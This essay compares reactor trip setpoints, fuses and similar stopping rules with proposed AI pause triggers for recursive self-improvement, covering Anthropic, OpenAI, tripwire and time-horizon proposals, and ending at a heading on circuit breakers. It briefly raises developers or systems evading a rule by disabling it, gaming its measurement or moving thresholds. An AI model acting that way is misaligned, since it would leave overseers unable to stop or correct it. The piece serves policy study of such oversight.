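# Reactor trips, trading halts, alert levels and stop-work rules as models for AI pause triggers

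## What a stopping rule consists of, and the triggers proposed for AI

A stopping rule is an instruction to halt an activity as soon as a stated condition holds. A nuclear reactor shuts down automatically when certain instrument readings pass a set value. Stock exchanges suspend trading after prices fall by a given amount, health agencies attach measures to the levels of an alert scale, and workers on a drilling rig or in a laboratory may halt a task they think is dangerous. In each case, people make the hard decision before anything goes wrong, so that nobody has to argue it out from scratch while losing money or falling behind a rival.

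Since 2023, AI developers have written stopping rules for themselves, and outsiders have proposed others. Both kinds are called *pause triggers*, meaning conditions stated in advance that should slow or stop AI development when met. The most disputed trigger in 2026 concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Developers have little experience with such rules, while the other fields have decades of it, including many failures. How much of that experience applies to AI is an open question.

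### The parts of a stopping rule

A household fuse has all the parts of a stopping rule. It is a thin piece of wire that carries the whole current of a circuit and melts before the cables in the wall get hot enough to start a fire. The *triggering quantity*, which is what the rule measures to determine whether to stop, is electric current. The threshold is the fuse's rating, which is 13 amperes in the plug of a British kettle. The wire itself carries out the stop by melting. The scope of the stop is one appliance or circuit, and the rest of the house keeps its power. To restart, someone has to fit a new fuse, and a careful person first finds out why the old one blew.

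A fuse's threshold depends on both the level of current and how long it lasts. A 13-ampere fuse will carry somewhat more than 13 amperes for a long time, and only a very large overload melts it immediately. A designer can therefore make a stopping rule lax by setting a high level or by allowing a long duration.

A fuse can fail in two ways. A *spurious trip* is a stop without the dangerous condition, as when the brief surge of current a motor draws at startup blows the fuse although the cable was never in danger. A *missed trip* is a failure to stop when the dangerous condition is present, as when someone wraps a blown fuse in kitchen foil to avoid replacing it and the next overload melts the cable's insulation. A higher fuse rating gives fewer spurious trips but more missed ones, so the choice of rating depends on how much harm each kind of failure does.

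Another kind of missed trip can happen whatever the fuse's rating. A person who touches a live wire can die from a current far below one ampere, which a 13-ampere fuse carries without blowing. Even a working fuse measures the wrong thing for this danger, so electricians add a separate device that compares the current flowing out with the current flowing back.

A fuse is an automatic stop because it cuts the current once its wire is hot enough, without anyone having to decide. If someone in the house smells scorching and throws the main switch, the stop is discretionary. It depends on that person being at home, awake and willing to cut the power over what may be a false alarm, but a person can also notice things that no designer thought of. Many real rules combine the two. In August 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, described one for its own training runs in *Pacing model development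 in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. When its monitoring software raises an alert of the highest priority, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. The staff still decide whether to pause the activity, but OpenAI expects them to do so if they cannot rule out a real problem in that time.

### Self-accelerating AI research

Self-accelerating AI research is AI development that speeds up because AI systems do a growing part of it. Better models write more of the code and run more of the experiments, so the next model arrives sooner and takes over still more of the work. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement. *When AI builds itself*, an essay published on 4 June 2026 by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines this as an AI system "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". Anthropic wrote that it had not reached that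 point and that the point was not inevitable, though Claude was by then writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase. The acceleration may not continue, because speeding up one part of a process shifts the bottleneck to another, and at Anthropic human review of code had already become the slow step. The company worries that the bottlenecks could be removed one after another. Small faults in how a model behaves could then compound as each model builds the next, too quickly for people to find them.

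In the same essay, Anthropic therefore called for "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", but it did not propose to stop on its own. It argued that one laboratory could pause immediately, but that this would mostly change who is in front. A worthwhile pause would require several well-funded laboratories, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to be able to verify that the others had stopped. This would be difficult because a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, and a laboratory that secretly continued could take the lead. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign-policy institute, called the idea "an extremely complex process of AI arms control", which seems fair.

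Anthropic added that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". These are three of the parts of a stopping rule, and Anthropic specified none of them. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* said more bluntly that there were no agreed thresholds for "too fast" and that no body had the standing to call a halt.

OpenAI has since taken a similar position on fully autonomous recursive self-improvement (RSI). "Fully autonomous RSI is not happening today," it wrote in September 2026, and Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes it as adding that nobody should pursue it until it can be done safely. This is a statement of intent. The developers' safety policies contain something closer to a trigger.

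### The idea of a tripwire

These policies generally take the form of if-then commitments. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Holden Karnofsky, Carnegie Endowment, 10 December 2024) describes the form this way: if an AI model has capability X, certain protections Y must be in place, and if necessary the developer delays deployment or development until they are. Karnofsky calls capability X a *tripwire*. He traces the first major discussion of if-then commitments to late 2023, and OpenAI published the first version of its own policy in December 2023. According to Karnofsky, the company policies did not explain how the companies had arrived at their thresholds.

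Karnofsky therefore set out criteria for tripwires. A tripwire should connect to a plausible account of how harm would occur. The protections it calls for should be hard to provide, since otherwise nobody needs a commitment. The damage without those protections should be very large. He looked for a nontrivial likelihood of losses above $100 billion, or a substantial likelihood of losses above $10 billion. The capability should be one that might appear fairly soon, and it should be described precisely enough to guide the design of a test.

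Six capabilities met these criteria well enough to go on his provisional list. Two concern chemical and biological weapons (helping an amateur, and helping a state programme), two concern cyber operations, and one concerns cheap mass persuasion. The sixth is the ability to take over AI research and development (R&D) from people, or to "dramatically accelerate" it. This definition has no numerical threshold. That is a minor fault in a list Karnofsky offered as a sketch to provoke argument, but a company and its critics could disagree indefinitely about what counts as "dramatically".

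He also proposed pairing each tripwire with a *limit eval*, the hardest test of the capability that anyone could in principle run. For weapons, this might mean having the model guide an amateur all the way through a harmless task of the same difficulty. The idea is awkward for AI research, because the hardest test is to let the system do AI research and see whether progress accelerates, and a positive result would come only after the acceleration had happened.

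### OpenAI's Critical threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, 15 April 2025) contains the most explicit trigger for self-accelerating research. A model reaches the first of its two steps, "High", when its effect equals that of giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. That step requires tighter security.

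OpenAI's trigger for stopping work is the "Critical" level, which a model reaches when it is "capable of recursively self improving (i.e., fully automated AI R&D)". Either of two signs is enough. The leading indicator is "a superhuman research-scientist agent". The lagging indicator is a model that brings about a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to its o3, in a fifth of the time that similar progress took in 2024, and keeps this up "sustainably for several months". OpenAI gives the example of a generational improvement in four weeks, which implies that one took about twenty weeks in 2024. Once either sign appears, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard".

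This has most of the parts of a stopping rule. The triggering quantity is the time that a generation of models takes, the level is one fifth, and the duration is several months. The stop is discretionary. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the result. Read literally, the halt ends once OpenAI has written down what adequate protection would be, which is an odd restart condition. That reading is probably too harsh, because elsewhere in the same document OpenAI requires the protections to work during development, but in either case OpenAI writes the standard itself.

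The one near-example of what OpenAI means by "halt" comes from its cybersecurity threshold, which carries almost the same instruction. In *Path to Astra*, of 1 September 2026, OpenAI said that its model Astra had met that threshold. In August, many training and evaluation jobs involving Astra had stopped until they met a stricter security standard, while those that already met it continued. The model then moved towards release with stronger safeguards. In practice, then, "halt" meant a partial stop that OpenAI lifted job by job as the protections were put in place.

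### A doubling, and a two-month line

The forum post *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* makes the sharpest criticism of the self-improvement threshold. It argues that the threshold triggers too late, that OpenAI certifies it without any outside evaluator, and that nobody can measure it because OpenAI defines neither a "generational improvement" nor "several months".

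The first complaint rests on a short calculation. If "several months" means six, then six months at five times the 2024 pace produces thirty months' worth of progress. Adding the progress made during the climb to that pace, the post arrives at roughly three years of progress before anything stops. This assumes that the acceleration levels off at fivefold. If it reached ten or twenty during those six months, the total would be much larger. The threshold's duration is a bigger problem here than its level, because the requirement that guards against a spurious trip over one lucky release also lets the process run for half a year.

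According to the post, Anthropic set its own threshold at a twofold acceleration, which would produce one year's worth of progress over the same six months instead of two and a half. A company would reach this threshold much earlier, but it is also closer to ordinary variation. Two good releases close together might look like a doubling of pace but would hardly look like a fivefold increase, so a company that chose the lower threshold would have to expect more false alarms or require a longer run of evidence.

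The post itself proposes a trigger based on a different quantity, the *time horizon* that METR publishes for each model. METR is an organisation that tests how much AI models can do unaided. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. The post proposes a halt when an independent body determines that this figure has passed two months. A good researcher working without AI needs about that long to write a paper that a leading machine-learning conference will accept. The post acknowledges that the number is somewhat arbitrary but defends the principle of committing to one.

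That defence seems right, since a definite line is harder to argue away than "superhuman", but this line has two problems. First, METR had already described the strongest model of spring 2026, with a time horizon of 16 hours or more, as near the top of what its tasks can measure, so the line is well beyond the present scale. Second, a time horizon measures how long a task a model can do, not how fast AI research is going. The two may move together, but if they don't, the rule could fail to trigger when research speeds up, just as a fuse can fail to blow when someone touches a live wire.

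### The proposals of November 2026

On 30 November 2026 both companies published new proposals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), outlined five principles for legislation, including "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". Under this principle, a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successor. Shirin Gupta, in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, quotes him comparing the wait to "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop". Control rods keep a reactor's chain reaction at a chosen rate by absorbing neutrons.

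This pause trigger is unusual because it fires for every model above some level of capability, whether or not anything is wrong, so nobody has to detect an acceleration. If each model helps to build the next, a 90-day wait allows at most four generations a year and a 60-day wait six, however fast the work in between. The wait also ends automatically. However, the rule doesn't limit how much each generation improves on the last, and it invites disputes over which models are powerful enough to count and when a model is finished. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Anthropic plans to try the idea on itself with a 14-day wait. That would allow up to 26 generations a year.

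Another of Amodei's principles is closer to the older tripwires. According to InfoCom's summary, the law would make it possible to block the training or use of a model whose capabilities had passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safety and security. The summary gives no figures for the limits.

In OpenAI's proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, call for developers to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. They suggest setting the thresholds by *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, alongside other tests, and they call perplexity "our closest approximation of model IQ". To pass the first threshold, a developer would have to show that people can still monitor what the model is doing. According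 to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the plan builds on an essay of 22 November by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who asked developers to agree on shared measures of progress. Altman and Brockman do not name a perplexity value at which developers should stop, but OpenAI has published its own perplexity measurements over time so that others can start to compare.

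Amodei does not regard his plan as a pause. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not get there first, that the benefits are great and that safe development is possible. He prefers the word *pacing*. *How to pace the US frontier*, a post from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a specified level of capability are developed in a given jurisdiction. Daniel Eth, quoted in TheZvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, compares pausing to stepping on a car's brakes and pacing to not bolting a rocket engine to the back. The two policies differ in the scope of what stops, but this has a limited effect on the design of a trigger, because both need something to measure and a point at which somebody acts.

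### Which of these texts are in force

OpenAI's April 2025 threshold appears to be still in force in December 2026, with a replacement on the way. On 18 August 2026 the company announced that it would "evolve our Preparedness Framework" to cover training as well as deployment, but two weeks later it was still applying the existing framework to Astra. OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) that it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices", by which it meant structured arguments, with evidence, that a training run is safe to continue. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to internal use, and again before public release. None of these announcements presents a third version of the framework or a new wording for self-improvement.

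The newer practice of reviewing safety at every stage exists alongside the older 2025 threshold. Work stops at each review unless someone has made the case for continuing, whereas under the threshold it continues until a sign appears.

The two-month line is a suggestion from outside the companies, and the plans of 30 November are proposals to legislators and competitors. Anthropic has begun to act on parts of its plan without waiting for a law. Gupta reports that American lawmakers expect to take up AI regulation again when the new Congress convenes in January.

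### The view that no pause is needed

Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, said "I don't really see the cause for concern" in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* (June 2026). To him, AI writing more of the code suggests that the technology is helpful, but not that it has made "a great leap". Mark Riedl of the Georgia Institute of Technology wrote of big AI companies "jumping on the 'recursive self-improvement' hype train". InfoCom reports that President Trump objects to strict rules because they could slow American progress and China could close the gap.

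Giansiracusa has a point, and Anthropic partly grants it. Its engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this figure almost certainly overstates the real gain. Still, doubt about whether the acceleration will come is a weak argument against having a trigger for it. If it never comes, a well-made trigger never fires, and the drawbacks are upkeep and any false alarms. Trump's objection is harder to answer because it applies even to a stop that is triggered correctly, if only one side has to obey it.

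Giansiracusa also thought a slowdown was "literally impossible", with "zero chance" of happening. Read literally, that claim has not held up, because OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks that summer and Anthropic has delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. But each company acted alone, and he was responding to a proposal for rivals to stop together, which they have not done.

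Other critics want a ban instead of a pause. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, answered Amodei's essay with "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control" (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*), and he has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to do so. A permanent ban is simpler than a pause because it needs no restart condition, but it is much harder to pass.

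### Four models from other fields

The AI proposals resemble older rules, sometimes explicitly, as with Amodei's control rod. Reactor engineers calculate a limit and set their instruments to trip before the reactor reaches it, and the two-month time horizon is an attempt at a similar threshold. Stock exchanges use short automatic halts that mostly end after a set time, much like a fixed waiting period. Epidemic alerts and the emergency classes of nuclear plants rise in steps with different measures at each, as do OpenAI's High and Critical levels. Stop-work rules on rigs and in laboratories take effect after an incident or one person's objection and need no calculated threshold. OpenAI's pause in the summer of 2026, which followed a security incident, is closest to these stop-work rules.

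These four models differ on five questions. Can anyone measure the danger well enough to set a threshold? How many false alarms will people tolerate before they bypass the safeguard? How easily can those under the rule evade it by disabling it, gaming the measurement or moving the threshold? Does the stop take effect before the process is out of control? Who decides that work may resume, and on what evidence?

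## The case for a calculated numerical limit: reactor trip setpoints

The forum post that proposed halting AI development at a two-month time horizon described the number as somewhat arbitrary. Reactor engineers calculate their thresholds. They start with the damage they want to prevent, work out what an instrument would read before that damage begins, and set the threshold far enough short of that reading to allow for instrument error. Anyone who thinks the threshold is wrong then has to point to a faulty input. On this view, a pause trigger for AI should also be calculated from the harm it is meant to prevent, because an arbitrary number is hard to defend once it becomes expensive to follow.

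A reactor trip, or scram, is the rapid shutdown of the chain reaction, usually by control rods that drop or shoot into the core. American regulations require a plant's operator to choose trip settings so that the automatic action corrects the problem before the reactor passes a safety limit. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants, describes acceptable ways to do this in a regulatory guide, *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation*. The guide's fourth revision (2021) mostly endorses an industry standard. An earlier draft (2014) explains the terms more fully, but the NRC never adopted it.

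### From the safety limit to the setpoint

A *safety limit* is a value that an important process variable must not pass if the barriers that hold in radioactive material are to stay intact. These barriers include the metal tubes around the fuel and the steel vessel around the core.

The next value in the chain is the *analytical limit*. Engineers simulate accidents, assuming that protective action begins when a measured variable reaches a given value and takes a given time to work. If the simulated reactor stays within its safety limits, the assumed value can serve as the analytical limit.

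The two limits usually apply to different variables, as an anonymous commenter pointed out in the NRC's *Response to Public Comments on Draft Regulatory Guide DG-1363* (2021). There are few safety limits, and sensors often cannot directly measure the variables they apply to. One solution is to combine several readings. Dominion, which ran several American nuclear plants, describes a trip at its Kewaunee plant that keeps the fuel from overheating in *Allowable Values for North Anna Improved Technical Specifications* (2010). No sensor can measure how close the fuel is to losing its cooling, so the system estimates this from five measurements: the coolant's temperature entering and leaving the reactor, its pressure, and the neutron flux in the upper and lower parts of the core.

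The *limiting trip setpoint* is the analytical limit minus an allowance for error. For a variable that is dangerous when low, such as coolant flow, engineers add the allowance instead. The *nominal setpoint* is the value staff aim for, which may be more cautious than the limiting setpoint.

Instruments change with age, so technicians test each channel, meaning the measuring chain from sensor to trip signal, at regular intervals. They feed in a known signal, record the value at which the channel trips, and adjust it if necessary. Three more values govern these tests:

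- The *as-left tolerance* is how far from the nominal setpoint the technicians may leave the channel when they finish.
- The *as-found tolerance* is how far the setpoint may have moved since the last test, in either direction, before they have to investigate.
- The *allowable value* is the furthest point towards danger at which they may find the setpoint before they must treat the channel as faulty.

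The as-found tolerance also limits movement in the safe direction. A channel that has started tripping much too early endangers nobody, but it may be failing, or somebody may have misjudged its accuracy.

Engineers should overestimate errors when calculating the setpoint, since this moves the trip further from danger, but underestimate them when calculating the as-found tolerance, because a generous tolerance would hide a failing instrument. In its 2014 draft, the NRC set the as-found tolerance to include 95% of the movements expected from a healthy channel. One in twenty tests of a healthy channel would then raise a false suspicion, which the staff considered a reasonable balance.

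### Why nobody knows exactly when a channel will trip

An oven thermostat set to 200 degrees may switch off at 197 one evening and at 204 the next. The NRC's 2014 draft makes the same distinction for reactors. The setpoint is a fixed value, while the *trippoint*, the value at which the channel really trips during operation, is random:

trippoint = measured setpoint + unknown error

A better test reduces the error but cannot remove it, because the test equipment has its own errors. An accident may also bring heat, radiation or shaking that were absent during the test. Engineers therefore cannot guarantee that a channel will trip before the analytical limit, but the allowance for error makes it very probable.

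The allowance is called the *total loop uncertainty*. In simplified form, Dominion's formula for it is:

total loop uncertainty = B + √(e₁² + e₂² + … + eₙ²)

The terms e₁ to eₙ are independent random errors, and B is the sum of the errors that always push the reading the same way. Random errors are unlikely to all be large and in the same direction, so the formula combines them with a square root, which gives a smaller total than adding them would. Errors of 3 and 4 units combine to 5 instead of 7. The formula adds one-sided errors in full. Some sensors, for example, compare a pressure with that of a reference column of water. If the column heats up in an accident, the reading shifts in a known direction, and engineers have to count the whole shift.

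Dominion's full formula has more than a dozen terms, including the sensor's calibration and drift, the room temperature and the power supply voltage. One term covers errors that don't come from the instruments. For example, hot and cold water can form layers in a pipe, so even a perfect thermometer may measure the temperature of one layer when the engineers want the average.

The square root is valid only if the errors are independent and either follow a normal distribution or are bounded by one. If two errors might depend on each other, adding them is safer. Dominion adds each electronic module's error to the error of the equipment that calibrates it before squaring the sum.

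### The 95/95 criterion

The formula needs a size for each error. Because nobody can state the largest error an instrument could ever make, the *95/95 criterion* instead requires 95% confidence that a range contains at least 95% of all errors.

The confidence requirement is needed because engineers estimate the range from a limited number of tests. Ten results may happen to lie unusually close together and make an instrument look better than it is. Engineers therefore multiply the spread of the results by a factor that grows as the sample shrinks. In the standard tables for a normal distribution, the range extends 1.96 standard deviations to each side of the mean if the true mean and spread are known, about 2.2 with 100 results, and about 3.4 with ten. An operator with less data therefore has to trip the reactor earlier.

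For some errors there are hardly any data, such as how a sensor behaves in an earthquake. The International Society of Automation's industry standard, *Setpoints for Nuclear Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2018), covers this case. As the NRC quotes it, engineers without enough data must choose a bounding value, document the basis for it, and treat it in the calculation as if it met the 95/95 criterion. The bounding value is still a judgement and may be wrong, but other people can see and dispute it, and it affects the setpoint by a known amount. This rule is probably the part of the method that would transfer most easily to a field with little data.

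### A worked example

Dominion illustrates the method with a trip on rising pressure. The analytical limit is 6.00 psig (pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure) and the total uncertainty is 1.39, so the calculated setpoint is 6.00 − 1.39 = 4.61 psig.

The uncertainty of 1.39 has two parts. The regular test checks most of the electronics that process the signal, and their errors come to 1.10. The test does not check the rest, which includes the sensor, and those errors come to 0.85. The square root of 1.10² + 0.85² is 1.39.

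The allowable value has to leave room for errors the test cannot detect, so it is 6.00 − 0.85 = 5.15 psig. If technicians find the channel tripping at exactly 5.15 and the untested part is off by the full 0.85 in the dangerous direction, the real trip comes at 6.00, just in time.

Many plants with Westinghouse reactors had instead calculated the allowable value by adding the whole expected error of the tested part to the setpoint, which gives 4.61 + 1.10 = 5.71 psig. According to Dominion, the NRC's staff found this unacceptable. If error in the tested part raises the trip point by 1.05 psi, the channel trips at 5.66 psig in the test and passes. If error in the untested part adds another 0.85 psi, the real trip comes at 6.51 psig, well beyond the analytical limit, even though the channel passed its test.

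| Value in psig | Method 1 (accepted) | Method 2 (accepted) | Method 3 (rejected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical limit | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| Allowable value | 5.15 | 5.15 | 5.71 |
| Calculated setpoint | 4.61 | 4.61 | 4.61 |
| Setpoint in use | 4.05 | 4.61 | 4.61 |
| Room left for untested errors | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.29 |

Method 3 correctly estimates the error in the tested part as 1.10, so its mistake is easy to miss. The setpoint of 4.61 is safe because two independent errors are unlikely to both be large in the same direction, and for that reason they are combined with a square root, which gives a smaller margin than adding them. But once a technician has measured one of the errors and found it large, that error is no longer a matter of chance, and the smaller margin is no longer justified.

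At a meeting in 2003, industry groups disagreed with the staff. They argued that the trip setpoint protects the analytical limit, and that the allowable value only confirms in later tests that the channel is behaving as the calculation assumed. This is a fair account of how engineers had used the two numbers, but the rule would still have allowed a plant to rely on the channel that trips at 5.66.

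The accepted methods also have drawbacks. Method 2 leaves only 0.54 between the setpoint and the allowable value, although the expected error of the tested part is 1.10, so the channel will fairly often test out of bounds. Method 1 avoids this by lowering the setpoint in use to 4.05, which brings the trip closer to normal operation and makes spurious trips more likely. Lowering the setpoint does not make Method 3 acceptable. With a setpoint of 4.00 and an allowable value of 5.71, a channel could move by 1.71, more than the uncertainty of the whole channel, before anyone declared it faulty.

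An AI pause trigger would need something like an allowable value as well as a stopping threshold, because capability tests, like pressure gauges, may go wrong.

### What operators gain from the calculation

In its 2014 draft, the NRC asked for methods explicit enough that analysts working independently would reach the same limits. Commercial need is not an input to these methods, so an operator who wants a higher setpoint has to show that the analytical limit is too low or that the instruments are better than assumed.

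The method also allows a smaller margin when measurement improves. The NRC's collection of comments includes a list of 26 plants and stations that had installed a more accurate ultrasonic flow meter. Because the meter reduced the uncertainty about how much heat the reactor was producing, the NRC let them raise their maximum power by between 1.3% and 1.7%. This changed the operating limit rather than a trip setpoint, but the same reasoning applies to both.

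Not every such request succeeded. According to the same commenter, the LaSalle County plant asked in 2006 to raise the limit on its cooling water from 100 to 101.5 degrees Fahrenheit, saying it would install more precise thermometers. The NRC refused because the plant had not shown that they were accurate enough for the smaller margin. The limit later rose to 101.25 degrees. A rule of this kind, unlike a round number chosen by negotiation, would give an AI developer a commercial reason to improve its measurements of danger.

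### Trips on a rate of change

Most reactor trips act on a level, but some act on how fast a level is rising. These rate-based trips are especially relevant to AI because OpenAI's Critical threshold and Anthropic's twofold acceleration are both thresholds on a rate.

*Reactor Trip System Instrumentation*, a page from the operating limits of the Callaway Plant in Missouri, lists both kinds. The ordinary trip on high neutron flux, which indicates the reactor's power, has an allowable value of 112.3% of rated power. The positive rate trip has an allowable value of 6.3% of rated power, with a time constant of at least two seconds. A rate trip compares the present flux with a smoothed record of the recent past, and the time constant determines how far back that record effectively reaches.

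With a time constant of two seconds, a sudden jump of more than 6.3% sets off the trip at once. A steady rise sets it off only if it is faster than about 3.15% of rated power per second and lasts long enough. A longer time constant would catch slower rises, so the limit on it is a minimum. The trip is meant for accidents such as the ejection of a control rod from the core, which can raise power very quickly from a low level.

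A reactor with a rate trip still needs a level trip. A rise of 3% per second would never set off Callaway's rate trip, but it would take the reactor from half power to 112.3% in about 21 seconds and set off the level trip. A rule for AI that measured only the speed of research would have a similar gap, because steady progress below the threshold could still lead to a dangerous capability.

Some reactors built by Combustion Engineering instead use a *variable high-power trip*, whose setpoint stays at most 10% of rated power above the reactor's current power. The setpoint falls automatically as power falls, but an operator has to raise it by hand as power rises, up to a fixed maximum. A reactor running at 20% power therefore trips at 30%, whereas a trip fixed at 112.3% would let the power rise more than fivefold first.

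With this arrangement, a reactor cannot reach full power without a series of deliberate human decisions. Altman and Brockman's capability thresholds would work much the same way. The weakness is that raising the setpoint can become routine for operators, and each decision then means little.

### Drift and the origin of the method

Engineers began calculating setpoints this carefully because instruments kept drifting out of range. One commenter on the 2020 draft recalled that drift beyond the permitted limits was the most frequent abnormal occurrence that American plants reported between January 1972 and June 1973. In 1975 the ISA, then the Instrument Society of America, set up a subcommittee on the problem. According to *Issue 3* in the NRC's list of generic safety issues, drift accounted for 10% of all event reports from 1976 to 1978, an average of 258 a year.

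Even so, the NRC judged that drift mattered very little for safety. Plants have several channels for each function and often measure more than one variable, and technicians correct drift at every test. In a serious accident, most of the relevant variables also change so quickly that a slightly wrong setpoint barely delays the trip. The NRC conceded that identical instruments under identical conditions may drift together, which would make having several channels less of a safeguard.

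Setting a threshold very precisely has little benefit when the variable rises quickly, but when it rises slowly, an error of a few per cent can delay the stop for a long time. A designer would need to know which case describes AI research before deciding how much effort to put into calculating the exact number.

The ISA published its standard in 1982, and the NRC endorsed it in 1986. Some operators still made basic mistakes. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 89-68* (1989) described what inspectors had found:

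- At Oyster Creek in New Jersey, the operator had chosen its margins arbitrarily and left out some sources of error. Several of the plant's channels had a history of exceeding their limits.
- At Zion in Illinois, some calculations allowed for 12 months of drift although the tests were 18 months apart.
- At Indian Point 2 in New York, several instruments had been drifting in one direction only, but the operator had combined their errors with the square root, as if they were random. This made the margin too small.
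- At Dresden 3 in Illinois, the operator had installed new instruments with more drift and a slower response, and had set them to the old setpoints without a new analysis.

Engineers have argued for decades about how much drift to allow for when instruments are tested less often. If an instrument can drift by 1% in six months and is tested once a year, the allowance should be 2% if the drift continues in the same direction. If the drift in each six months is independent of the last, it grows with the square root of time, and the allowance is 1.4%. Over two years, the allowances would be 4% and 2%. The Indian Point case shows that the more convenient assumption, independence, can be false, and that the operator could have discovered this by checking the direction of each change in its own records. In modern digital equipment, a setpoint stored in software does not drift, but the sensor that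 feeds it still can.

There was also a long disagreement over which number should be legally binding. The NRC's independent advisers, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reported in their letter *Proposed Final Revision 3 to Regulatory Guide 1.105* (1999) that the staff had designated the allowable value. Westinghouse argued for the trip setpoint, because technicians control where they leave a setpoint but not where they later find it. Everyone agreed that safety did not depend on the answer, and the revised guide permitted either. In 2006 the NRC told operators to judge a channel mainly by how far its setpoint had moved, and later guidance made the limiting trip setpoint the value that protects the analytical limit.

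### The 2014 draft and its critics

The NRC's 2014 draft would have tightened the rules. The industry's main objections appear in the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Comments on Draft Regulatory Guide DG-1141* (2014), which the trade association submitted with comments from individual companies.

The most important objection was about the chance of tripping too late. The NRC reasoned that if 95% of errors fall within the allowance on either side, only half of the remaining 5% are in the dangerous direction, so the chance of passing the analytical limit because of measurement error is at most 2.5%. The Institute replied that the NRC had already approved a method that allows 5%. Since only errors in one direction are dangerous, a designer who accepts 5% can use an allowance of 1.645 standard deviations instead of the roughly two that the draft would require.

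In Dominion's example, if the 1.39 allowance is entirely random and equals two standard deviations, this change would shrink it to 1.14 and raise the setpoint from 4.61 to 4.86 psig. GE Hitachi, a reactor manufacturer, argued that the stricter figure would add almost nothing to safety but could cause significantly more spurious trips.

The critics also disliked the draft's requirement to add up drift linearly. Duke Energy, which runs several plants, agreed that this was usually the best approach but said that extrapolating from a short period to a long one could give absurdly large allowances. If operators also used those figures for the as-found tolerance, they would be less likely to notice a failing instrument.

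NuScale Power, a reactor developer, thought that the NRC was focusing on the wrong errors. It argued that analytical limits already contain large margins, because the analysis may assume the worst point in the fuel's life, the hottest weather and a component failure all at once. Calculating small instrument errors more precisely would therefore take up engineers' time for little benefit. The Institute concluded that the draft did not address any significant safety issue.

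The NRC did not adopt the draft. The ISA took the criticisms into account when it revised its standard, and the NRC endorsed the new version without exceptions in February 2021. The 2021 guide keeps the 95/95 criterion but does not repeat the 2.5% figure, and it describes the dispute over drift without choosing between the addition and square-root methods. The NRC stated that the criterion, combined with redundant channels, gives reasonable assurance. Paul Rebstock, the technical lead of the 2014 draft, formally dissented from the text that replaced it, but the NRC made no changes in response. His supporting papers are public, though the NRC's *DG-1363 Nonconcurrence Support Documents* carry a notice that they have no regulatory significance.

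Rebstock's dissent gives some support to the view that the regulator gave way to the companies it regulates, but the two sides disagreed only over a narrow range. In the example, they would have differed by a quarter of a pound per square inch. A calculation cannot determine how much risk people should accept, so the choice between 2.5% and 5% remained a matter of judgement, but the calculation confined the disagreement to that choice. OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds for the acceleration of research differ by a factor of two and a half, and neither company has published a calculation that would explain the difference.

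### What the method presupposes

A designer first needs a known safety limit. Reactor engineers can find one by heating fuel tubes and pressurising vessels until they fail, and the results don't depend on anyone's opinion of nuclear power. Nobody has a comparable figure for how fast AI research can go before people lose the ability to oversee it.

Some reactor trips have no analytical limit. Dominion's plants had backup trips that the safety analysis did not rely on, so there was no limit from which to calculate their setpoints. Some of these trips also lacked an estimate of total uncertainty. Dominion wrote that the process is then "subjective" and should use the best available information. A numerical pause trigger for AI would currently have much the same problem, but it would have to serve as the main protection.

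The method also depends on a validated model that links the reading to the harm. The analytical limit comes from a simulation, so it is only as accurate as the simulation's predictions of how a real reactor would behave. If the model is wrong, even a perfectly accurate instrument will trip the reactor at the wrong moment. For AI, the reading might be a time horizon or the number of weeks between models, but we lack a tested account of how human control changes as that reading changes.

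Finally, the method needs calibration data, meaning repeated measurements of a known quantity that show how far the instrument strays. Technicians can apply a known pressure to a gauge, but developers have no AI system whose true contribution to research is known against which to check their tests. Where data are missing, the standard calls for a documented bounding value. That works when one or two errors out of a dozen are unknown. If developers had to bound every error this way, the allowance could become so large that the calculated setpoint would lie below the present level of AI, and the rule would require an immediate stop.

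## The case for a short automatic halt: stock-exchange circuit breakers

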